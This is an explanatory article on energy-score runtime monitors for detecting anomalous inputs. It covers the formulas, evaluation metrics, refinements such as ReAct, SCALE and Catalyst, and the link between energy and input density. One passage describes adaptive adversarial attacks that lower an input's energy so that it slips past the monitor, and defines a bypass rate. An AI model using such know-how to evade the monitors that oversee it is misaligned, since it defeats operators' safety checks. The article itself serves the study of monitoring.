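# Energy scores as runtime monitors for anomalous inputs and model behaviour

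## What is an energy score, and what does a runtime monitor do with it?

An energy score is a single number that measures how poorly an input, or an input paired with an output, fits what a machine-learning model has learned, so unusual cases score higher than familiar ones. Engineers can compute it from the raw outputs of a model they already have or train a separate model to produce it. A runtime monitor is a component that scores an AI system's inputs or outputs while the system runs. When the score crosses a threshold, the monitor triggers an action such as a refusal, a call for a human operator, or a switch to a simpler and safer mode.

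Image classifiers show why such a component is useful. An ordinary classifier must assign every input to one of a fixed list of categories. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar images, gives the example of an animal classifier that receives an image of a car. The classifier will still name an animal, and it may assign that answer a probability close to 100%.

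### Logits, softmax and energy

The final layer of a neural classifier with K classes outputs K real numbers called logits, one for each class. A large logit means strong evidence for its class, but logits can take any value and have no fixed sum. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. These probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the largest is the softmax confidence. The older way to detect anomalous inputs is to flag any input for which this confidence is low.

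Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score as a replacement, on the ground that softmax confidence can be arbitrarily high for inputs far from the training data. For an input x with logits f₁(x) to f_K(x), the score is

E(x) = −T log( exp(f₁(x)/T) + … + exp(f_K(x)/T) )

where log is the natural logarithm and T is a positive constant, the temperature, equal to 1 unless stated. In words: exponentiate the logits, add them up, take the logarithm and flip the sign. The largest logit dominates a sum of exponentials, so the energy sits close to minus the largest logit. At T = 1 it can fall below that value by at most log K, which is about 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

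Two inputs can have the same softmax confidence but different energies. Suppose a three-class classifier produces the logits (10, 2, 1) for one input and (5, −3, −4) for another. For the first input, the exponentials of the logits are about 22,026.5, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to about 22,036.6. The softmax confidence is 22,026.5 divided by 22,036.6, or about 0.9995, and the energy is minus the logarithm of 22,036.6, or about −10.0. For the second input, the exponentials are about 148.41, 0.05 and 0.02. The confidence is again about 0.9995, but the energy is about −5.0.

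The second set of logits is the first with 5 subtracted from every entry. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives the same probabilities for both sets. The energy also depends on the logits' overall level. If familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones, a monitor can use that level to help tell the two kinds of input apart.

Liu and colleagues report a real pair like this from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as airplanes and birds. One input was a CIFAR-10 picture and the other was a picture of a house number. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11, so the sum of the exponentials was roughly sixty times as large for the CIFAR-10 picture as for the house number.

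The energy reflects the overall level of the logits but shows little about how the evidence divides between classes. The logits (9.3, 9.3, 1) also give an energy of about −10.0, although the classifier is split evenly between two answers and its softmax confidence is only 0.50. A monitor that used energy alone would treat this input like the clear-cut one with logits (10, 2, 1). A low energy is evidence that the input resembles the training data, but it is much weaker evidence that the model's answer is right.

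### Where the energy comes from

The term "energy" comes from statistical physics, where a system in contact with its surroundings spends more time in low-energy states. The Gibbs distribution gives each state a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the state's energy and T is the temperature. Dividing by the sum of exp(−E/T) over all states, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

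Machine learning took up the idea through small networks of two-valued units. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) gives the standard account. In a Hopfield network, each unit is either +1 or −1, and symmetric connections of different strengths join the units. The network's energy is low when units with a positive connection agree and units with a negative connection disagree. If the units flip at random, each with a probability that depends on its neighbours, the network becomes a Boltzmann machine, and in the long run it visits each overall state with the frequency given by the Gibbs distribution. David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published a learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines in 1985, and Liu and colleagues trace energy-based learning back to that work.

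Two decades later, *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) turned the idea into a general framework. In it, energy measures how compatible an observed variable X, such as the pixels of an image, is with a variable Y to be predicted, such as a label, with lower values meaning greater compatibility. The model predicts by searching for the Y with the lowest energy, and it learns by lowering the energy of correct answers and raising the energy of incorrect ones.

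The tutorial by LeCun and colleagues already outlines such a monitor. One use they list for a model is detection, such as detecting faces in images, where a program compares the energy of the label "face" with a threshold. They add that the designer generally does not know the threshold in advance, so training must produce energies that rise steadily as the image looks less like a face. They also warn that energies are uncalibrated, meaning that their units are arbitrary. An energy of −7 can therefore mean different things in two models, and a threshold that works for one classifier may not work for another.

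Liu and colleagues apply this framework to an ordinary classifier by defining the energy of an input x paired with a label y as minus the logit for y. The Gibbs distribution over labels is then the softmax function, and its partition function is the sum in the softmax denominator. The energy score E(x), which physicists call the Helmholtz free energy, is minus T times the logarithm of that sum, so every softmax classifier already computes nearly everything needed for the score.

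This partition function is easy to compute because it has only one term per class. A Gibbs distribution over inputs is much harder to handle because its partition function runs over every possible image. Dai and Du describe that partition function as often unknown and intractable. The softmax function gives the probability of each label for a given image, but not the probability of the image itself, which a classifier's energy may or may not track.

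For monitors, an "energy-based model" is a model trained to assign each input one number, which is low for data like its training data and high for other data. The "energy distance" used in statistics is a different concept that measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

### Score, threshold and action

The simplest monitor computes the energy E(x) of an input x, accepts the input if E(x) is below a threshold λ, and raises an alarm otherwise. Almost all the research concerns the score, but how useful the score is in practice depends on the threshold and the action the monitor takes.

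Operators usually have plenty of normal data and few examples of what will go wrong, so they set the threshold on normal data. Liu and colleagues choose it so that a high fraction of familiar inputs pass. For a fixed-threshold deployment, *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026), a detector that combines energy with two other signals, uses the score that 95% of held-out normal images fall below. Such a monitor is set to flag 5% of normal inputs, so a camera system that sees 10,000 ordinary images an hour would raise about 500 false alarms in that time. That may be tolerable if the system responds by saving the image for later review, but not if it responds by stopping a vehicle.

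The sign convention for energy scores varies between papers. Liu and colleagues use negative energy, so familiar inputs score higher and the detector raises an alarm when the score is too low. Zhang and colleagues, and Gursoy and Mansard, use the opposite convention, in which higher scores mean stranger inputs. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gets the direction wrong in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, writing that unfamiliar inputs usually have lower free energy than familiar ones, whereas Liu and colleagues found that they usually have higher free energy.

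### What the alarm might mean

Researchers have aimed energy scores at several different problems, and success at one of them implies little about the others.

The original aim was to detect unfamiliar inputs. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the kind of data the model was trained on, and out-of-distribution if it does not. The boundary is not always clear, and papers draw it differently. For a classifier trained on certain breeds of cats and dogs, Valdenegro-Toro counts foxes, houses and breeds missing from the training set as out-of-distribution. Zhang and colleagues define the boundary by label. They count a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still recognise the dog.

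They also divide outside inputs into near and far. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, near means other pictures of particular objects, such as bottles and apples, and far means digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand categories, they could not separate the groups by meaning, so they sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near sets partly because those sets were chosen for being difficult.

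An attacker makes an adversarial input by slightly altering an ordinary picture until the classifier gives a wrong answer. In many of Gursoy and Mansard's tests, no pixel changes by more than 4/255 of the brightness range. The picture still looks normal to a person. A non-adaptive attack aims only to fool the model, while an adaptive attack also aims to fool the monitor by giving the input a low energy. A monitor can do fairly well against non-adaptive attacks and still fail against adaptive ones. The bypass rate is the share of successful adversarial inputs that the monitor accepts.

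False outputs are a separate problem, because the input may be ordinary. Valdenegro-Toro attributes language models' fabricated answers, or hallucinations, to inputs unlike their training data. That can only be part of the explanation, because models also consistently get some training examples wrong, according to the same lecture notes. Energy can also be low when the answer is little better than a coin toss, as the evenly split logits above show.

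Forbidden behaviour is the hardest case to fit into the framework because it can look ordinary. A request for help with a burglary can use common words in a common order, and a robot can make a forbidden movement that occurs many times in its training data. The formula for E(x) does not specify what a system is allowed to do. Someone has to build the rule into the energy, either by training a model to give permitted behaviour low values and forbidden behaviour high ones, or by adding a term. For robots, Dai and Du describe adding a term. One energy is low for plausible trajectories, another is low for trajectories that avoid obstacles, and their sum is low only where both are.

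### How researchers grade a monitor

The most common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. For example, if three normal inputs have energies of −12, −10 and −7 and three anomalous ones have −9, −6 and −5, the anomalous input has the higher energy in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. Random guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means that the score tends to rank normal inputs as more anomalous than anomalous ones. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but a monitor needs a threshold when it is in use.

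The usual threshold measure is FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Papers differ on whether normal inputs or outliers count as positives. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, and their FPR95 is the share of outliers that also pass. They report that energy scores cut the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 18 percentage points. *In or Out?* (2023) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) define FPR95 the same way.

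The OpenOOD benchmark treats outliers as the class to detect. As Gursoy and Mansard describe it, the benchmark's evaluator sets the threshold where the detector first catches 95% of the outliers, and reports FPR95 as the false-alarm rate, the share of normal inputs flagged at that threshold.

The two definitions of FPR95 can give very different results. For example, a detector might give normal inputs energies spread evenly between −12 and −8, 90% of outliers an energy of −3, and the other 10% an energy of −11. A threshold near −8.2 passes 95% of normal inputs and the 10% of outliers at −11, so FPR95 is 10% by Liu and colleagues' definition. To catch 95% of the outliers, the threshold has to drop to −11, where it flags three quarters of normal inputs, so FPR95 is 75% by OpenOOD's definition. The AUROC is 92.5% in both cases, because the detector and data are the same.

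Becktor, Schöller and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared earlier results for *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), a paper on classifiers for autonomous ships. They found that papers cite one another while switching between the two counts without saying so, and they proposed the names FPR95-ID, where normal inputs are the positive class, and FPR95-OOD, where outliers are. The names have not become standard, so an FPR95 figure is hard to interpret without knowing which convention the paper uses.

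Liu and colleagues' version of FPR95 is more directly useful for running a monitor, because an operator can set its threshold from normal data alone. It gives the share of the tested outliers that the monitor would miss while flagging 5% of normal traffic. The OpenOOD threshold depends on the outliers' scores, which an operator seldom has in advance. Gursoy and Mansard make a similar point about their own results, and advise anyone deploying the detector with a fixed threshold to calibrate it on held-out normal data.

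## How is the score taken from a classifier, and how can it be improved?

Liu and colleagues turn an ordinary classifier into a monitor without retraining it. Apart from the threshold, the only setting is the temperature T, which they advise leaving at 1. When they raised T to as high as 1,000, the energies of familiar and unfamiliar images became harder to tell apart, and the monitor missed more outliers.

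They expect familiar inputs to have low energy because of the way classifiers learn. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. At T = 1 this loss is

loss = −f_y(x) + log( exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)) )

Each training step raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the softmax probability of the correct label, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own label's probability. The correct logit comes to dominate the sum in the energy formula, so Liu and colleagues conclude that training lowers the energy of the training data overall. A short calculation shows that in the simplest case, where a small step moves the logits directly by those amounts, the energy falls whenever the correct label already has more than half of the probability.

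However, the loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. Unfamiliar images don't enter the loss, so training affects their energies only indirectly. Low energy on familiar inputs is therefore a tendency that has to be checked by experiment. The further claim that energy tracks an input's probability needs a separate argument.

### Why prefer energy to softmax confidence?

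Liu and colleagues base their preference on an identity that holds at T = 1:

log(softmax confidence) = E(x) + largest logit

The logits (10, 2, 1) from the earlier example have an energy of about −10.0005. Adding the largest logit, 10, gives −0.0005, and e raised to that power is 0.9995, which is the softmax confidence.

Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit than unfamiliar ones, so these differences offset each other when the two are added together. For the CIFAR-10 picture and the house number described earlier, the identity implies that the largest logits were about 11.19 and 7.10, which cancels almost all of the four-point difference in energy when softmax confidence is calculated. Liu and colleagues therefore call softmax confidence a biased score for detecting outliers.

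The identity is exact, but whether energy detects unfamiliar inputs better than softmax confidence depends on how real networks behave. Softmax confidence would be the better detector if a network gave unfamiliar inputs large logits with small gaps between them.

### What did the score gain in 2020?

The main tests used a WideResNet, a convolutional image classifier, trained on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories. The outliers came from six sets of images: Textures, SVHN (house numbers), Places365 (scenes), iSUN (scenes), and cropped and resized versions of LSUN (scenes). Below, "missed outliers" means FPR95 as Liu and colleagues define it. All figures in the table are percentages averaged over the six sets.

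| Method | CIFAR-10, missed | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, missed | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.04 | 90.90 | 80.41 | 75.53 |
| Energy | 33.01 | 91.88 | 73.60 | 79.56 |
| Mahalanobis detector | 37.08 | 93.27 | 54.04 | 84.12 |
| Outlier Exposure | 8.53 | 98.30 | 58.10 | 85.19 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 3.32 | 98.92 | 47.55 | 88.46 |

The last two methods train the classifier on examples of outliers, so the fair comparison for plain energy is with the first three rows.

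On CIFAR-10, the share of outliers missed fell by 18 percentage points, but the AUROC rose by only one. The AUROC fell on two of the six sets, from 88.50 to 85.22 on Textures and from 91.89 to 90.96 on SVHN. Energy still missed fewer outliers than softmax confidence on both sets at the 95% threshold. Because the AUROC covers all thresholds, energy must have missed more at some others. An operator who wanted a false alarm rate below 5% couldn't assume that energy would still miss fewer outliers.

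The average makes the CIFAR-100 result look stronger than it is, because most of the improvement came from cropped LSUN, where the share of missed outliers fell from 66.54% to 35.32%. Over the other five sets, the average share fell only from about 83% to about 81%, and energy did slightly worse than softmax confidence on SVHN.

The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from the centre of the nearest class, did much better than energy on CIFAR-100 on average, but its results were very uneven. It missed 21.23% of the resized LSUN images and 91.18% of the cropped ones, while energy missed 79.47% and 35.32% respectively. Both sets show scenes from the same collection, which suggests that each detector was responding partly to the resizing or cropping. Liu and colleagues point out that the Mahalanobis detector needs tuning, whereas energy does not.

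In another test, with SVHN as the normal data, using energy instead of softmax confidence reduced the share of missed outliers from 22.52% to 13.83%, so the advantage wasn't limited to the CIFAR datasets.

### Energy fine-tuning

A classifier's energies may not separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs well, because nothing in ordinary training asks for this. Liu and colleagues therefore also train the separation directly. They take a finished classifier and continue training it on normal images together with a large set of outliers, adding a penalty to the usual loss:

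penalty = average over normal images of [max(0, E(x) − m_in)]² + average over outliers of [max(0, m_out − E(x))]²

The two constants are called margins. A normal image is penalized only if its energy is above m_in, and an outlier only if its energy is below m_out. With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, a normal image with energy −20 is 3 too high and adds 3² = 9 to the penalty. An outlier with energy −9 is 4 too low and adds 4² = 16. A normal image at −25 and an outlier at −3 add nothing. The total loss is the ordinary classification loss plus 0.1 times the penalty.

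Unlike the ordinary loss, this penalty fixes the level of the logits. Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin that only required outliers to have higher energies than normal images. The difference between the groups could then stay steady while the energies drifted, and they found training with two margins more stable. One reviewer of their paper remained unconvinced that two margins were necessary, but accepted that they were worth keeping if they consistently preserved the classifier's accuracy.

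The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, excluding pictures that also appear in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Ten passes of training took about six minutes on one graphics processor. The share of outliers missed fell from 33.01% to 3.32% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 47.55% on CIFAR-100. Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that trains a classifier to spread its softmax probabilities evenly over the classes for outliers, missed 8.53% and 58.10% with the same training data. The classifier's classification error hardly changed, falling from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and rising from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100.

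These figures come from a single training run, so they don't show how much the result varies between runs. Another reviewer asked whether it was realistic to have outliers to train on, and whether training on one kind would help detect another. The experiment partly answers the second question, since the six test sets differed from the training outliers, but the training helped more on some sets than on others. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the share of outliers missed fell from 85.82% to 28.97% on SVHN but only from 79.47% to 64.83% on resized LSUN. Whether suitable training outliers are available depends on the application. Varied photographs are easy to find on the web, but equally varied examples of unusual readings from a particular machine's sensors may be much harder to collect.

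The main text of the paper by Liu and colleagues appears to swap the search ranges for the two margins. It gives −3, −5 and −7 for m_in, and −15, −19, −23 and −27 for m_out. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, a normal image and an outlier could both have an energy of −10 without penalty, so the training wouldn't separate them. The appendix gives the opposite order, with a best m_in of −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, and a best m_out of −5 for both. A plot there also uses −3, −5 and −7 as values of m_out.

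The formula itself seems to be right, since the software library pytorch-ood also applies m_in to normal data and m_out to outliers (*Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy*). Later papers give different values. *AUTO* (2023), on adapting detectors while they are in use, lists the defaults in reversed order, with m_in = −7 and m_out = −25. *Know Your Space* (2022), on medical images, uses −20 for normal data and −7 for outliers, which creates a gap.

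Good margins depend on the range of energies a classifier produces, and later work tries to reduce this dependence. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (2024) rescales the energies within each training batch, so the targets are always 1 for normal data and 0 for outliers (in that paper, normal data score higher). *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) keeps the margins but varies the outlier margin according to how common the classes are. Botschen (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, instead generates synthetic outliers and lowers their energies during training to give the classifier harder examples.

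### Clipping activations: ReAct

Several other methods leave the classifier as it is and change how the logits are calculated. In a typical image classifier, the second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each unit (2,048 in ResNet-50, a widely used network). Each logit is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant, with a different set of weights for each class. A few very large activations can therefore produce a large logit, and a low energy, even if the rest of the image looks nothing like the training data.

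*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) compared activations in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For normal images, the average activation was nearly the same from unit to unit. For outliers, it varied much more, with sharp peaks at some units. To limit these peaks, the method replaces every activation above a limit c with c, then computes the logits and the energy as usual.

This example shows how clipping can reverse a ranking. Suppose a classifier has three units and two classes, A and B, with weights (3, 3, 3) for A, (1, 0, 1) for B and no bias terms. A familiar input activates all three units, while an unfamiliar one has a single large peak. Activations are clipped at c = 1.

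| Input | Activations | Logit A | Logit B | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, before clipping | 1.2, 0.9, 0.8 | 8.7 | 2.0 | −8.7 |
| Unfamiliar, before clipping | 3.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 9.9 | 3.2 | −9.9 |
| Familiar, after clipping | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 8.1 | 1.8 | −8.1 |
| Unfamiliar, after clipping | 1.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 | −3.4 |

Before clipping, the unfamiliar input has the lower energy, so no threshold could reject it and accept the familiar one. After clipping, a threshold of −6 separates them. Clipping works here because the unfamiliar input's low energy came from one unit. The threshold would still accept an unfamiliar input that activated all three units moderately.

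Sun and colleagues set c at the 90th percentile of activations on normal data. They chose that percentile using images of random noise, so it didn't depend on the outliers in the final tests. Those outliers came from iNaturalist (plants), SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures. On ImageNet, the average share of outliers missed fell from 58.41% to 31.43%. The gain was much smaller on Textures alone, where the share fell from 53.72% to 47.30%. On CIFAR-10, the average fell only from 35.60% to 32.91%.

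The clipping limit strongly affects how many outliers are missed. With the limit at the 99th percentile, the ImageNet classifier missed 44.57% of outliers, and at the 65th it missed 74.62%, which is worse than with no clipping. Clipping at the 90th percentile also reduced classification accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%. A system can avoid this loss by using the clipped activations for the energy and the original ones for the label, which only requires computing the last layer twice.

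### Dropping weights and rescaling activations: DICE, ASH and SCALE

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, trace the problem instead to units that contribute little to a given class on familiar images. Outliers can activate many of these units, and their small, noisy contributions add up. Before the monitor goes into use, DICE multiplies each last-layer weight by its unit's average activation on normal data, keeps the weights with the largest products and permanently sets the rest to zero. The share of missed outliers fell from 58.41% to 34.75% on ImageNet and from 68.45% to 49.72% on CIFAR-100. Combining DICE with ReAct reduced the ImageNet figure to 27.25%, so the two methods seem to remove partly different errors.

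ASH (activation shaping) chooses which activations to keep for each input individually and needs no statistics from the training data. In *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) set the smallest activations to zero, often as many as 90% of all activations, and tried three treatments for the rest. On ImageNet, the method missed 50.32% of outliers when the remaining activations were left unchanged, 22.73% when they were all given the same value, and 22.80% when they were multiplied by a factor that depends on how much of the total activation was removed. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the remaining activations.

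Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, separated the two steps and found that pruning harmed detection while scaling helped. Their method, SCALE, keeps every activation and multiplies them all by exp(r), where

r = sum of all activations ÷ sum of the largest activations

In the preferred setting, the largest activations are the top 15%. If these make up half of the total, r is 2 and the multiplier is about 7.4. If they make up 80%, r is 1.25 and the multiplier is about 3.5. Outliers tend to have more of their activation concentrated in a few units, so SCALE enlarges their logits less, which widens the energy gap between them and normal inputs. Multiplying all the activations by the same number keeps the logits in the same order, apart from any effect of the added constants. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 76.18%.

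SCALE missed 12.57% of outliers on CIFAR-10, compared with 15.05% for ASH and 26.55% for plain energy. On ImageNet, with the OpenOOD test sets, it raised the AUROC from 75.89 to 81.36 for near outliers and from 89.47 to 96.53 for far ones. A later variant, *AdaSCALE* (2025), also adjusts the scaling according to an estimate of how unusual each input is.

The evidence that pruning is harmful is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that pruning alone steadily lowered the AUROC as they removed more activations. Djurisic and colleagues had earlier found that pruning alone raised the AUROC on ImageNet from 86.17 to 89.04, but they used a different selection of outliers. In both sets of results, rescaling brings the larger gain.

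### Catalyst

In most convolutional networks, the last convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, for each unit, and the unit's final activation is the mean of that grid. Two channels can have the same mean even if one has a single strong peak and the other a weak response everywhere. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) uses information from before this averaging. It takes the mean, standard deviation or maximum of every channel, clips large values as ReAct does, and adds up the results. It then multiplies the negative energy by this sum, so an input with strong responses across many channels scores as more familiar.

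They also re-ran the earlier methods on the same networks. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, averaged over the four outlier sets that Sun and colleagues used.

| Method | What it changes | Missed outliers (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | Nothing | 57.48 | 87.05 |
| DICE | Drops weights | 35.65 | 90.94 |
| ReAct | Clips activations | 30.77 | 93.27 |
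| ReAct with DICE | Clips activations and drops weights | 25.41 | 94.10 |
| ASH | Prunes and rescales activations | 22.83 | 95.12 |
| SCALE | Rescales activations | 21.89 | 95.32 |
| Catalyst (channel means) | Multiplies the finished score | 28.42 | 93.23 |
| Catalyst with ReAct | Clips activations and multiplies the score | 17.02 | 96.18 |

Hassan and colleagues report that Catalyst, combined with ReAct, reduces missed outliers by 22.25% on ImageNet, 32.87% on CIFAR-10 and 27.94% on CIFAR-100, relative to the best earlier result. In percentage points, these reductions are 4.9, 6.5 and 13.4. The gains were marginal when the task was to tell CIFAR-10 pictures from the similar pictures in CIFAR-100, and all the tests used convolutional networks.

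The results only partly support the idea that averaging throws away useful information. On CIFAR-10, using each channel's maximum missed 16.59% of outliers, compared with 24.85% for the mean, so the detail lost in averaging helped there. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the mean did slightly better than the maximum. The network already computes that mean, so the gain must have come from how Catalyst uses it.

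Comparisons between these methods also depend on who runs them. Xu and colleagues and Hassan and colleagues both tested SCALE and ASH on CIFAR-10, with the same type of network and the same six outlier sets. SCALE missed fewer outliers than ASH in Xu and colleagues' tests (12.57% against 15.05%) but more in Hassan and colleagues' (19.88% against 11.71%). A difference of a few points in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

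### Training for better energies without outliers

Training can also improve the score when no outliers are available. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for ten more epochs on ImageNet, giving more weight to the images whose activations looked most typical of normal data. With SCALE as the detector, the AUROC on near outliers rose from 81.36 to 84.01. Ten extra epochs of ordinary training alone raised it from 81.36 to 82.67, so about half of the gain came from training for longer.

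Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that a few weights in the last layer often dominate a classifier's decision. An outlier that happens to activate the units attached to those weights can get a large logit. DICE keeps these weights and drops the others, whereas Xu and Yang limit their influence. During training, they cap each weight's contribution (the weight multiplied by its unit's activation), so the network has to rely on more of the weights. They also apply the cap when computing the energy.

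On CIFAR-10, Xu and Yang's method raised the energy score's AUROC from 87.58 to 91.57 for near outliers and from 91.21 to 94.55 for far ones. In the same comparison, ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE all did worse than plain energy. The gain was much smaller on a 200-class version of ImageNet, from 82.50 to 82.52 for near outliers and from 90.86 to 91.46 for far ones.

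## Does low energy mean that an input is probable?

Liu and colleagues justify the energy score with theory as well as experiments. They call it "theoretically aligned" with the probability density of the inputs, so that a high energy means an improbable input. If that were right, an operator could read an alarm as a sign of an improbable input, and would have some reason to trust the score on kinds of input that nobody has tested.

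The claim treats the classifier as a model of images and labels together. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write out the steps. Suppose that the logits define a joint density

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

where Z is the total of exp(f_y(x)) over all labels and all possible inputs. Adding up over the labels gives p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z at T = 1, and taking logarithms gives

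log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z

Z is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by energy would be the same as ranking them by density, and the monitor would not need to compute Z.

The algebra is correct, but the assumption in its first step needs support. Dai and Du note that the same energy function can define either a joint distribution or only a conditional one, depending on the partition function. Ordinary training fits only the conditional distribution, which is the softmax probability of a label given an image. It never compares p(x) with how often different images occur.

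### One classifier, many energies

The earlier example subtracted 5 from every logit, but the number can also be any function c(x) of the input. Adding c(x) to every logit of a trained classifier does not change the softmax probabilities, so the predictions and the training loss stay the same for every image. The energy, however, changes from E(x) to E(x) − c(x).

Since c can be any function, the energy can be too. Choosing c(x) = 2E(x) turns the energy into −E(x), which reverses the ranking. The CIFAR-10 picture and the house number described earlier have energies of −11.19 and −7.11, so this choice subtracts 22.38 from every logit of the first and 14.22 from every logit of the second. The confidences are still 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies are now 11.19 and 7.11, so the monitor ranks the CIFAR-10 picture as more anomalous than the house number. An AUROC of 92% would become 8%. The original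 and modified classifiers have the same loss on any training set, so the loss cannot determine p(x).

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe a case where such a shift arises naturally. Suppose the input is a single number x, and two equally common classes follow bell curves centred on 2 and −2 with variance 1. The logits −½(x − 2)² and −½(x + 2)² give the correct class probabilities, and their energy equals minus the log density plus a constant. Both expanded logits contain the term −½x². A classifier can drop this term and use 2x − 2 and −2x − 2 instead, which a single linear layer can compute.

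| Input | Softmax confidence, both versions | Energy with the x² term | Energy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, midway between the classes | 0.50 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| x = 2, the centre of a class | 0.9997 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| x = 10, far outside both classes | 1.00 | 32.00 | −18.00 |

Both versions classify perfectly, so more data or longer training would not correct the second. Its energy is far lower at x = 10, eight standard deviations from the nearest class centre, than at that centre.

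### Does training lower the energy of familiar inputs?

Liu and colleagues' argument that training lowers the energy of normal data rests on the training step described earlier. Taken directly on the logits, it raises the correct one in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers the others in proportion to p_i, where p_i is the probability of label i. A small change in logit i changes the logarithm of the sum of exponentials by p_i times as much. Adding up these effects gives

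change in log-sum-exp ∝ p_y − (p₁² + … + p_K²)

The energy is minus the log-sum-exp, so it falls when this quantity is positive and rises when it is negative.

With two classes and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.82. If the first class is correct, its probability minus this sum is 0.9 − 0.82 = +0.08, and the energy falls. If the second class is correct, the difference is 0.1 − 0.82 = −0.72, and the energy rises nine times as fast. The argument that training lowers the energy assumes that the correct logit dominates the sum of exponentials in the energy. In the second case, the wrong logit dominates, and the energy rises because training lowers that logit.

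For inputs with these probabilities, the energy falls on average only if the first class is correct more than 90% of the time. At exactly 90%, the two effects cancel: 0.9 × 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.72 = 0. A network flexible enough to learn nearly all of its training labels will exceed 90% on its training images, so the tendency that Liu and colleagues describe is plausible for those images. But it comes from fitting the labels and is not a general property of the loss.

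Real training also adjusts the weights rather than the logits directly, and the same weights process every image. A step that lowers the energy of a training image may therefore lower the energy of a house-number image too. Detection depends on the difference between the two energies, which this calculation does not determine.

### How real networks limit the freedom

The loss allows such shifts, but they may be small in real networks. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) note that each unit's last-layer weights in their networks sum to almost exactly zero across the classes. They attribute this to small starting weights and to weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training. The loss doesn't change the sum, because its updates to a unit's weights cancel across the classes.

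If the added constants also sum to zero, the logits of every input sum to about zero, and an arbitrary c(x) is no longer possible. This makes the energy well defined, but it does not turn it into a density. The log probability of each class equals its logit plus the energy. Averaging over the classes removes the logits and leaves

E(x) = average over the classes of log p(class | x)

In such a network, the energy depends only on the softmax probabilities. The logits (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4) give the same probabilities but different energies, so the network could not produce both.

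Low energy then means that the classifier gives the other classes very small probabilities. If there are ten classes and the other nine share the remaining probability equally, a confidence of 0.99 corresponds to an energy of −6.12, and a confidence of 0.9999 to −10.27. Low energy may be a useful sign that an input is familiar, but it contains no information about p(x) beyond what is in the label probabilities.

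### A score that does match a density

Morteza and Li propose a modified energy score called GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement). They assume that the activations in the second-to-last layer follow a Gaussian distribution for each class, and that all classes have the same covariance and the same share of the data. GEM replaces each logit with −½ times the squared Mahalanobis distance between the input's activations and the class centre, and then takes the log-sum-exp as usual. Under these assumptions, GEM equals the log density of the activations plus a constant, and Morteza and Li prove that a detector using it accepts and rejects the same inputs as an ideal detector based on the true density.

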